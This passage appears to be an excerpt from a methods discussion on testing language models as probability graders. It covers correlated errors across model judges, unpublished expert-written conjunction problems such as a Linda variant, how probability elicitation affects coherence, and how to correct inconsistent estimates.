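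The result applies only to the model in the trial. Three more models would not be three independent raters, because models often make the same mistakes. In one comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 10 repeats.

Experts should write new problems and keep them unpublished, so that the problems cannot be in the model's training data. Some pairs should look nested but not be nested. For example, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a version of the Linda problem that states that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the movement. The second option is correct. Such pairs would expose a model or human rater that has only learned to prefer the first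 or shorter option.

The team should also obtain probabilities the same way the finished grader will. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models for the probabilities that a label applied and that it did not, which should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the total was off by an average of 0.29 when they read the probabilities from the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, it was off by 0.064. They asked Jev every question twice and found that this error was about five times what its random variation would produce. Asking each question twice would also show how many of a model's conjunction errors are due to chance.

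If the model breaks the rule, the team still has to work out which of the two numbers to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes using the evidence and reasoning behind both numbers to decide how to correct them. A team could test this by giving the model back both numbers and the reasons for them, asking for a revision, and checking whether the revised numbers are closer to the experts' verdicts.
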